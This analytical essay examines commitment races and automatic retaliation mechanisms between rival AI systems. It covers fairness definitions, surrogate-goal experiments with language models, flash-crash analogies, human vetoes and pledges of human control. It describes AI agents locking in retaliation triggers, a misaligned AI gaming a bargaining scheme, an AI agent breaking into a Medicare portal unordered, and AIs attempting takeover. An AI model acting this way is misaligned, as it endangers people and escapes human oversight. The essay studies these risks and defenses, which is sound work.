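Limits on what a rival may take are easier to reconcile than guaranteed minimum shares. If each system forbids the other to take more than 45 of 100 available megawatts, both can comply and leave 10 unused. Limits still conflict if one system forbids something the other considers essential. System A might treat any scan of its network as an attack, while system B relies on those scans to check that A is not preparing to strike and treats a blocked scan as the start of a strike. One of them will then retaliate whether the scan succeeds or fails. The two criminal codes in Herman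 Kahn's doomsday example had the same fault.

The safer promise can become the more dangerous one when the two sides disagree about what counts as an attack. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war.

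The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two respectable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of computing power, each unit is worth one point to whoever uses it, and B can use at most 5 units.

| Idea of fairness | A's share | B's share |
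|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 3.33 |

If B uses the Nash solution and A uses the other one, B treats A's claim to 6.67 units as bullying, and A treats B's claim to 5 the same way. Their claims add up to 11.67 units when only 10 are available, although neither has asked for more than it considers fair.

A retaliation mechanism can itself break the rival's rule. If A's threat depends on malware already hidden in B's systems, B may count that malware as an attack. Each side could then see its own strike as retaliation and the other's as the first attack.

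Two retaliation rules are compatible if both systems can do what they need to do without triggering either rule. To check this, system A needs to know system B's rule before locking in its own, but a commitment race gives A a reason not to find out.

### The case that capable agents would not race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that commitment races arise only among agents foolish enough to reward a commitment. In his view, a sensible agent decides what it considers fair and rejects greedier demands just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them.

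In the splitting game, suppose B considers 5 points each fair, A has bound itself to demand 7, and a refusal leads to a fight in which each loses 20. If B refuses slightly more than 2 times in 27 (about 7.4 per cent), A averages slightly less than 5 points and would have done better to ask for 5. This is what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance, and it can work without B promising certain war. If A makes the demand anyway, B averages about 1.3 points instead of the 3 it would get by always yielding. But A has no reason to make the demand if it knows about the policy beforehand.

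Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for agents to limit the damage if they disagree about what is fair. Each agent lists fallback deals, with each deal worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side than the one before. The two lists eventually meet at a deal that wastes something but is better than fighting. Neither agent can gain by starting its list from a more selfish idea of fairness.

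Updateless decision theories offer another hope. An updateless agent that learns of a threat does what it would have chosen to do in this situation before it learned anything, rather than what would be best given what it now knows. That may mean ignoring the threat. Such an agent seems not to need to hurry, because it can work out later what it would have wanted to commit to earlier. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky rejects the idea that such an agent must avoid learning things. He argues that information should not harm a rational agent unless another agent punishes it for knowing something and loses by doing so.

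The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents do not have to rush. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is a system far more capable than people.) It deals mainly with superintelligences so far apart that they learn about each other only by simulation. Each can think for as long as it likes, provided it makes its own commitment before examining the other's.

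Both sides could still ask for too much, so the post proposes punishment in proportion to the overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. The process ends with 47 per cent each, so a small misjudgement wastes 6 per cent of the pie instead of starting a war.

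Under the same rule, larger mistakes lead to much larger losses. If both commit to taking 60 per cent, each ends up with 20 per cent, and if both commit to taking two thirds, each ends up with nothing. The rule also requires punishment that can be applied in small amounts, so it can't work with a mechanism that can only wreck a rival's power supply.

### Where the replies press

Kokotajlo agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but doubts whether people will build such agents. Developers might give an AGI a standard theory of choice that weighs only consequences, or the AGI might pick one up early in training. Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes an AGI to commit before it is clever enough to know better, in reply to the objection that no AGI would be stupid enough to make a disastrous commitment.

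DiGiovanni (2023) questions the fair-minded policy itself in an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. The policy prevents conflict if nearly every powerful agent adopts it with the same idea of fairness, or if the others choose their demands in response to it. But the fair-minded agent avoids choosing its own policy in response to theirs, for fear of exploitation, and the others may reason the same way. If A commits to demanding 7 without looking at B's policy, because it expects most opponents to yield, B's policy cannot discourage that demand, and they fight about 7.4 per cent of the time.

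Honest disagreement produces nearly the same risk. In the computing example, if each side would lose 20 units in a fight and A claims 6.67, B has to refuse a little over 6 per cent of the time to make the extra claim unprofitable. A is not bluffing or bullying by its own standards, so it may not back down.

The fallback lists have a different weakness, which is that an AI may refuse to join the scheme. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that is confident its opponent will back down. This AI stays out because it expects that if it joined, the opponent would make a bolder demand, since the worst outcome would no longer be possible. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have done if the AI had refused to join, which is harder than proving what it will do.

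Updateless agents can avoid careless commitments, such as one made only because the agent had not thought of another fair solution, but the underlying conflict remains. Each may decide in advance not to let its demand depend on the other's, and then they are again playing chicken without seeing each other's choices. Soto adds that there is no general rule for which information should influence an updateless agent's actions. The agent has to judge this by its initial beliefs, and two agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

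Greater intelligence might not prevent these races. Soto compares the problem to the board game Go, where a machine finds it harder to beat a copy of itself as it improves, though not harder to beat a human. More intelligent agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that letting agents read each other's programs could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, although it might also enable safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the bargaining that leave no party worse off.

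A note added on 13 April 2025 to the post with the most confident title put the chance that its solution works at 75 per cent. Another note three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by making an exception for opponents that had turned themselves into immovable bullies before they could have known about the exception. It loses nothing by yielding to them, because its leniency cannot have encouraged them. But if agents make this exception, becoming an immovable bully benefits an agent after all, and the race may return.

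The claim that nobody needs to hurry also applies better to distant superintelligences than to rivals on one planet. A cannot easily avoid hearing B's public announcements, and A may have only a few months before B completes a new weapon.

The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Kokotajlo expects AGIs, on the whole, to cooperate better than people do. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more opponents will accept fair demands than greedy ones. But both think the optimists are too confident. The optimists' case depends on powerful agents reaching compatible ideas of fairness before they make binding commitments.

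### What people do when they can bind themselves

A laboratory experiment gives the optimists some support. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first commit to a minimum share, at the same time and with no way to back out.

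A self-interested proposer should not commit in this game, because waiting and then matching the responder's demand is at least as good. The responder can exploit this by demanding 10 euros. In practice, both sides mostly committed to about half the money. In the later rounds, these pairs lost almost none of it, while people playing without commitments kept losing some through rejected offers. Players changed partners each round, so nobody was protecting a reputation with a particular opponent.

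The result counts against the idea that binding commitments naturally lead to greedy demands. But an equal split is an obvious compromise when bargaining over money, and rivals with different needs may not have one. The participants also had several rounds to learn, and a failed bargain cost them only a few euros in potential winnings. Two AI systems that misjudged each other's red lines might not get another chance to bargain.

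Language models have bargained cautiously too. In games between different models, Affonso found that average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the amount available, and 20 of the 25 models took very few risks. The models could not bind themselves, so these games did not involve a race to commit first. In Payne's crisis games, where the pressure was much greater, models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62 to 85 per cent of games, depending on the model. That shows they can apply the idea to a conflict, but does not show that they would rush to commit.

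### Triggers built in a hurry

A race to commit first affects the size of a demand and also gives the owner of a retaliation mechanism a reason to lock in the trigger before testing it properly.

Suppose another month of testing A's trigger would cut the chance of a mistaken strike from 3 to 1 per cent, and each side would lose 50 points in such a strike. The testing would then save each side 1 point on average. In the splitting game, A gets 4 points less for coming second than for coming first. If A thinks the delay would raise its chance of coming second by more than 25 percentage points, it does better for itself by skipping the test.

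If B reasons the same way, each side faces the extra risk from both triggers and loses 2 points on average. The race adds no value to offset these losses, because the two shares add up to 10 whoever wins.

A short test might not reveal much anyway. If a trigger misfires once in 20 years on average, a month of testing has about a 0.4 per cent chance of catching a misfire, and a full year has about a 5 per cent chance. The owner would need about 60 years of testing to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one. Running many copies at once would shorten this, but copies using the same data would make many of the same mistakes. If a rival might commit next month, the owner has no time for a long test or for running many copies.

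Haste also affects the definition of an attack. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) points out that commitment races might push early AGIs to bind themselves before they have thought of some relevant possibilities. For instance, a designer working before 2026 might not have considered that a rival's AI agent could break into a server without anyone ordering it to. A trigger locked in then could treat such an intrusion as an act of war.

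The same work proposes agents that reconsider a commitment when they become aware of a possibility they had missed. A retaliation mechanism could include a similar provision, but one broad enough to cover unforeseen mistakes might also let the owner avoid retaliating.

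## Ways to make automatic retaliation less dangerous

An owner can reduce the danger of a mistaken strike by making the retaliation mechanism slower, easier to stop or less destructive. Most of these changes reduce deterrence, and each gives a rival something new to exploit. Nobody has tried them on a real retaliation mechanism between AI systems, so the evidence comes from nuclear strategy, financial markets, game theory and experiments with language models.

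### Waiting for confirmed damage

The simplest change is to make the mechanism wait. After the trigger registers an attack, the mechanism retaliates only if clear evidence of serious damage arrives within a set time. Perimeter followed a similar rule when it waited for nuclear explosions.

The right delay depends on how long false alarms last. The American alert of 3 June 1980 ended after 33 minutes, so a one-hour delay would have outlasted it. Accidents involving AI agents can take much longer to sort out. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. In such a case, requiring serious damage before retaliating matters more than the delay.

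Waiting also gives the attacker time to find and destroy the weapon. Suppose A's weapon has an 80 per cent chance of surviving B's first strike, and B then has a 2 per cent chance of destroying it each hour.

| Delay | Chance that the weapon survives to retaliate |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 1 day | 49% |
| 5 days | 7% |
| 1 week | 3% |

An owner can wait before retaliating only if its ability to retaliate can survive a first strike. In the strike-and-answer game, A deters B if the chance of retaliation, *R*, is at least 5 per cent. A can therefore wait five days in this example, but not a week. If the weapon had only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the first strike, A could wait about 34 hours. With less than a 5 per cent chance, A would have to fire on early warning or give up the threat.

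An AI system may survive an attack more easily than a state, because it can store copies of itself in many places. But its weapons may be less durable. If it plans to retaliate with malware hidden in B's networks, B can use the delay to remove the malware.

B could also exploit the damage rule by attacking in small steps, each too minor to count. A could guard against this by adding up damage over several months, but the total would then include damage from ordinary faults.

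Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states are less likely to automate nuclear weapons in dangerous ways if they are confident they can strike back. They would gain little from a faster response and would be exposed to the new system's faults. A state that fears losing its leaders or weapons within minutes might accept those faults to respond faster. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than countries with secure arsenals.

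Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test claims about AI and nuclear stability. The Soviet Union built Perimeter out of fear of a decapitation strike, which fits the argument. But an autocrat who distrusts the army might automate retaliation to remove soldiers who could disobey, even if the weapons are secure.

If Horowitz is right, A benefits when B's ability to retaliate would survive an attack, because B can then use a slow and careful trigger. Advances in AI could make that ability less likely to survive by exposing weapons that are now hard to find. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that swarms of reconnaissance drones may soon make mobile missile launchers more vulnerable, and that the launchers' owners might respond by preparing to launch more warheads on warning. Horowitz is less sure, because a launcher can move after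 a drone spots it and before a missile arrives.

### The flash crash

Two mechanisms that react to each other can turn a small mistake into a large exchange before anyone understands what is happening. Stock markets have had accidents of this kind.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. A report by the two American market regulators that September traced the fall to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts tied to the price of shares. The program sold faster when trading volume in the previous minute was higher, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised trading volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts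 but ended it holding only about 200 more than before. American prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had been placing large fake orders, so the crash may not have been entirely accidental.

Futures prices stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Regulators then introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares that moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

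Automatic retaliation mechanisms could form a loop if each treats the other's response as a new attack. A minimum interval between strikes would interrupt that loop and give people time to find out whether the first strike was a response to a real attack.

But an exchange can halt every trader at once, and no one has that power over rival AI systems. If only A pauses, B may keep striking. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that day, but nobody can undo a strike.

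A predictable pause may speed up the actions it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed them twice in four days, and regulators dropped it, partly because investors seemed to be selling early to avoid being locked in. A rival that expects a pause in the fighting might likewise strike as much as it can beforehand.

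### Smaller strikes

A mechanism can also do less damage when it fires. Retaliation in the strike-and-answer game leaves B at −95, which is far more than A needs if B is almost sure to suffer it. Rearranging the deterrence condition gives the smallest loss, *C*, that deters an attacker with 5 to gain:

*C* = 5(1 − *R*) / *R*.

| Chance of retaliation, *R* | Smallest loss that deters |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95 |
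| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 0.56 |

If A raises *R* from 50 to 90 per cent, it can cut the strike to a ninth of its size. Protecting the weapon better would raise *R* and make each mistake less harmful without making mistakes more common. A more sensitive trigger would also raise *R*, but it would do more harm than good if it made mistakes more than nine times as frequent.

B may accept a small fixed penalty if it has enough to gain. If the prize were worth 50 to B instead of 5, a loss of 0.56 would no longer deter it. A could instead scale its retaliation to the damage it suffers, which is easier for A to measure than B's gain. However, B may gain a great deal from a quiet theft that damages nothing, and retaliation scaled to damage might not deter that.

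Matching responses can also escalate if the two sides measure damage differently. Suppose each side counts harm to itself as one and a half times what the other side would count, and retaliates in full. A mistaken strike of 10 then leads to strikes of 15, 22.5, 33.75 and about 51. If each side instead responds with only 40 per cent of the harm it counts, the strikes shrink from 10 to 6 to 3.6, and their total never exceeds 25.

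Baliga and colleagues warn that an unsure defender may choose a weaker weapon. This warning applies less to an automated rule, which can specify in advance which evidence triggers which weapon. The limit on damage is safest when the weapon itself cannot exceed it. In Payne's simulated crises, accidents turned two limited choices into all-out nuclear attacks, which could not have happened if the weapons had been capable of only limited damage.

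### Someone who can stop it

A person may recognise a mistake that no sensor can detect, such as an order that makes no sense in the circumstances. The usual objection is that a rival has less to fear from retaliation that somebody can stop.

The effect of letting a person stop a strike depends on when they would intervene. Suppose that *R*, the chance that A's mechanism retaliates against a real attack, is 90 per cent, and that the mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake in a year. If the person stopped half of the justified strikes and 95 per cent of the mistaken ones, *R* would fall to 45 per cent, which is still nine times what A needs to deter B. The chance of a mistaken strike in a year would fall to 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of what it was.

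However, B may expect the person with the veto to stop every retaliatory strike, because retaliating would only make A worse off. B could also attack and then threaten to attack again unless that person calls off the retaliation.

A could limit the veto to questions of fact, so that the person could certify that no attack had taken place but could not forgive a real one. Someone desperate to prevent a war might still lie, so A could give the job to a third party that loses nothing when A retaliates. That would remove one motive for lying, but B could bribe the third party or destroy it before attacking.

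The designers must also decide what the mechanism does if it loses contact with the person. If the mechanism fires, a broken cable can start a war, as it could have with the timer that Soviet planners rejected. If it holds fire, B can prevent retaliation by cutting the cable. The Arms Control Association wants binding rules under which autonomous weapons switch themselves off when they lose radio contact with their controllers. This is sensible for a drone on patrol, but not for a system like Perimeter, which had to work after losing contact with headquarters.

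The association also proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, and requiring a person to carry information from one to the other. An error in the warning software then couldn't directly trigger a launch order. A person would have to assess the warning first, which is the step Podvig considers most dangerous to automate.

A human check on automatic retaliation works only if the person is willing to doubt the machine's output. Horowitz describes experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so training might help. Horowitz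 also suggests that slightly too little trust in a missile-warning algorithm could be a useful safeguard.

### Threatening something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that people give their AI agent so that rivals will threaten something whose loss would be harmless, instead of something the people care about. The threat is meant to remain just as strong.

Suppose B's owners put digital tokens where A's mechanism can destroy them. The owners value the tokens very little, but they train B to care about losing them as much as it cares about losing its side's cities, and they prove this to A. A then aims its mechanism at the tokens instead of the cities. B still expects to end up at −95 if it attacks, so it holds back. If A's trigger fires by mistake, B's owners lose the tokens but not the cities. If the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent a year, and the owners would lose 1,000 from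 a strike on the cities but 2 from a strike on the tokens, changing the target reduces their average yearly loss from 10 to 0.02.

An ordinary deposit would have to be valuable enough to deter B by itself, so its owners would lose a lot if a mistake were made. The deposit might also lose its value over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that sums that are huge today may seem trivial if AI produces enormous economic growth. With a surrogate goal, the deposit's importance depends on B's goals rather than its market price.

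The arrangement could still go wrong after a false alarm. If B cares about the tokens as much as about its cities, it may respond to losing them by striking A's cities. To prevent this, A's owners need to give A a surrogate goal too, and both mechanisms have to target deposits. A also has to believe that B really cares about the tokens, or it will keep its weapon aimed at B's cities.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives another example. Two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. Their programs demand 50 and 80 per cent, and because these demands clash, one AI sets off a doomsday device. The AIs could instead keep their demands and add a clause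 saying that, if the demands clash, each side will attempt a takeover without using any doomsday device. They might still fight, but the fight would be less destructive.

A clause that makes conflict less harmful can encourage the other side to demand more, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to refuse the clause in that case. A retaliation mechanism has a similar weakness if its owners expect a mistake to burn only tokens, because they then have less reason to test the trigger.

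The group thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal has no stake in the surrogate threats, so it may demand too much. In a commitment race, an agent may not have time to adopt the surrogate goal first. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal.

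### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 stories with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its directory, and threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would normally give in to the first.

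The researchers tried a simple prompt that explained surrogate goals, and they tried fine-tuning (further training on examples). They also tried a three-step method in which a model checks whether a story contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and passes the new story to a fresh copy of the model, which decides how to respond without having seen the original. In a variant, they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

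They also checked for side effects using 1,216 stories in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these stories and not waste effort saving banknotes.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 points if the model reasoned first, over 10 if not |
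| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the best overall results because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. It did not work well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 stories. They also tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Newer models might follow even the simple prompt.

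Getting sensible behaviour to copy also took some effort. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers rewrote the instructions to correct both problems.

In these stories, the model only has to decide whether to give in to extortion, whereas deterring an attack would require an agent to hold back from an action it would otherwise take. The experiments also had no rival to convince, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate goal works only if the threatener trusts that it is real. The three-step method puts the goal in code around the model. B's owners could quickly remove that code, so A would need continuing proof that it was still in place.

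Translating a threat into a surrogate is also harder when more parties are involved. A strike on B's power grid might draw in B's ally, but burning B's tokens would not, so it is unclear which surrogate threat would be equivalent to the strike.

### Where safe Pareto improvements exist

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study which conflicts allow safe Pareto improvements. In their method, the players commit to playing a symbolic version of the game. They write down moves, and an agreement determines the real outcome of each combination of moves.

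One example is a game of chicken in which each driver gets 3 points if both swerve and −9 if both drive on. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree always to swerve in reality. Each instead writes down "swerve" or "dare", and payments give them the scores those choices would have earned. If both write "dare", each pays 12 to an outsider and ends up with −9, as in a crash. The outsider buys the right to this total of 24 in advance. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. The drivers split that price, so each is a third of a point better off than in the original game, whatever they write.

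Under this scheme, a payment to an outsider replaces a collision, much as the loss of a deposit can replace the loss of a city. The outsider profits if the two sides clash, so it would have a strong reason to fake an attack if it could. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider cannot influence the players.

They prove that, with a willing outsider, improvements exist in nearly every game that is not purely a contest over fixed winnings. The conditions are stricter if the players can pay only each other, and this game of chicken does not meet them. In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, allowing payments made improvements much more common than under earlier methods. Because payments can shift gains from one side to the other, they also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

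Random games are a poor guide to military standoffs, but the same mathematics applies to the strike-and-answer game. To preserve a player's incentives, the method may only multiply all of that player's results by one positive number and add a fixed number. If A loses more from a strike than B gains, peace gives the best total, so both sides' results from peace must stay at 0. Moving B's −95 closer to 0 would then also shrink the 5 it gains from an unanswered strike, leaving B worse off in that case. B's results therefore cannot change at all.

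A safe Pareto improvement of this type can reduce A's losses. If an unanswered strike would cause A a loss of 10, the two could agree that B takes a payment of 5 instead, which gives B the same gain and halves A's loss. But no improvement of this type can reduce B's loss from retaliation, as B measures it. Such an improvement can only reduce harm to A, to bystanders, or to people whose losses B's goals don't count. A surrogate goal reduces harm to the last group. None of these models includes a trigger that can fire by mistake, so applying them to accidents is an extrapolation.

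### When retaliation is meant to disarm

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the original threat as a threat to do something the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. A smear campaign and revenge on a city both fit that description. A strike on the servers carrying out an attack does not, because it may stop the attack.

Suppose A would lose 2 by destroying B's servers but prevent 30 in further damage, for a net gain of 28. If A would also lose 2 by burning B's tokens but prevent no damage, switching to the tokens would leave A 30 worse off after a real attack. The switch is therefore not a safe Pareto improvement, and A would refuse it.

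B could try to make up the difference by installing a switch that shuts down its attacking systems whenever the tokens burn. A mistaken firing would then cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is far better than a bombed data centre. A would have to trust that B could not bypass the switch during a war. But if B could bind itself that reliably to stop an attack, it could probably bind itself not to start one, and A would hardly need to threaten it.

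Surrogate goals are therefore better suited to punishing an attacker than to disarming it. An owner who wants both could automate only the burning of the deposit and let people decide whether to destroy the servers. But if A expects that within minutes it will no longer be able to decide, it will want to automate the disarming strike too, and a mistake would then be as destructive as before.

### Pledges of human control

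Rivals could also agree not to automate retaliation. Horowitz lists four states that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices, and in November 2024 China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons.

Russia is not on Horowitz's list, although Jensen and colleagues count it among the states that have made some form of pledge. Its position matters more than most because it has Perimeter. The states most likely to want an automatic trigger are those least confident of being able to strike back, and Horowitz warns that they may also be the least willing to sign an agreement.

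After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting describes Xi's position more generally, as a call to keep AI always under human control. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

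Bessent's wording covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, but "involved" is a weak word, because a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system months before it fired would arguably have been involved in the launch. Even a promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons might allow a leader to decide in advance and let a machine carry out the launch. Horowitz suggests a more specific agreement that would let states use AI in early warning but require a human in every launch decision, which would restrict "dead hand" systems and automatic triggers.

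In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who writes for the Arms Control Association, argues that keeping a human "in the loop" is necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to the principle. He proposes a binding agreement, regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants states to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Giving up those plans would probably protect against false alarms better than a human check would, since a person with five minutes to decide may simply accept what the screen shows.

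### What AI rivals could check

An AI system would find it hard to verify a rival's pledge of human control. As Horowitz notes, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. Secure hardware could show that A's program waits for a signature before it strikes, but not that a person provides the signature or thinks before doing so. A would also have to show that it has no hidden second mechanism, which is much harder than proving that one device exists.

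A hidden automatic trigger deters nobody, so A has little reason to cheat by installing one in quiet times. A would be more tempted in a crisis, when it could install a trigger within minutes and announce it. By contrast, a country that breaks a missile treaty usually needs months to build more missiles, which gives its rivals time to notice. A physical gap might be easier to police than software. If somebody has to connect a cable by hand before a weapon can receive orders, B can check periodically that the cable is disconnected, and A needs time to connect the cables at all its sites.

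Rivals could also agree to tell each other about accidents. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he credits with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict between the two navies. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, September 2026) announces a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, and reports that their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

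A warning through such a channel would have to arrive before the rival's mechanism fired. OpenAI took 83 days to warn the operators of the Medicare portal, but A could wait only five days in the earlier example.
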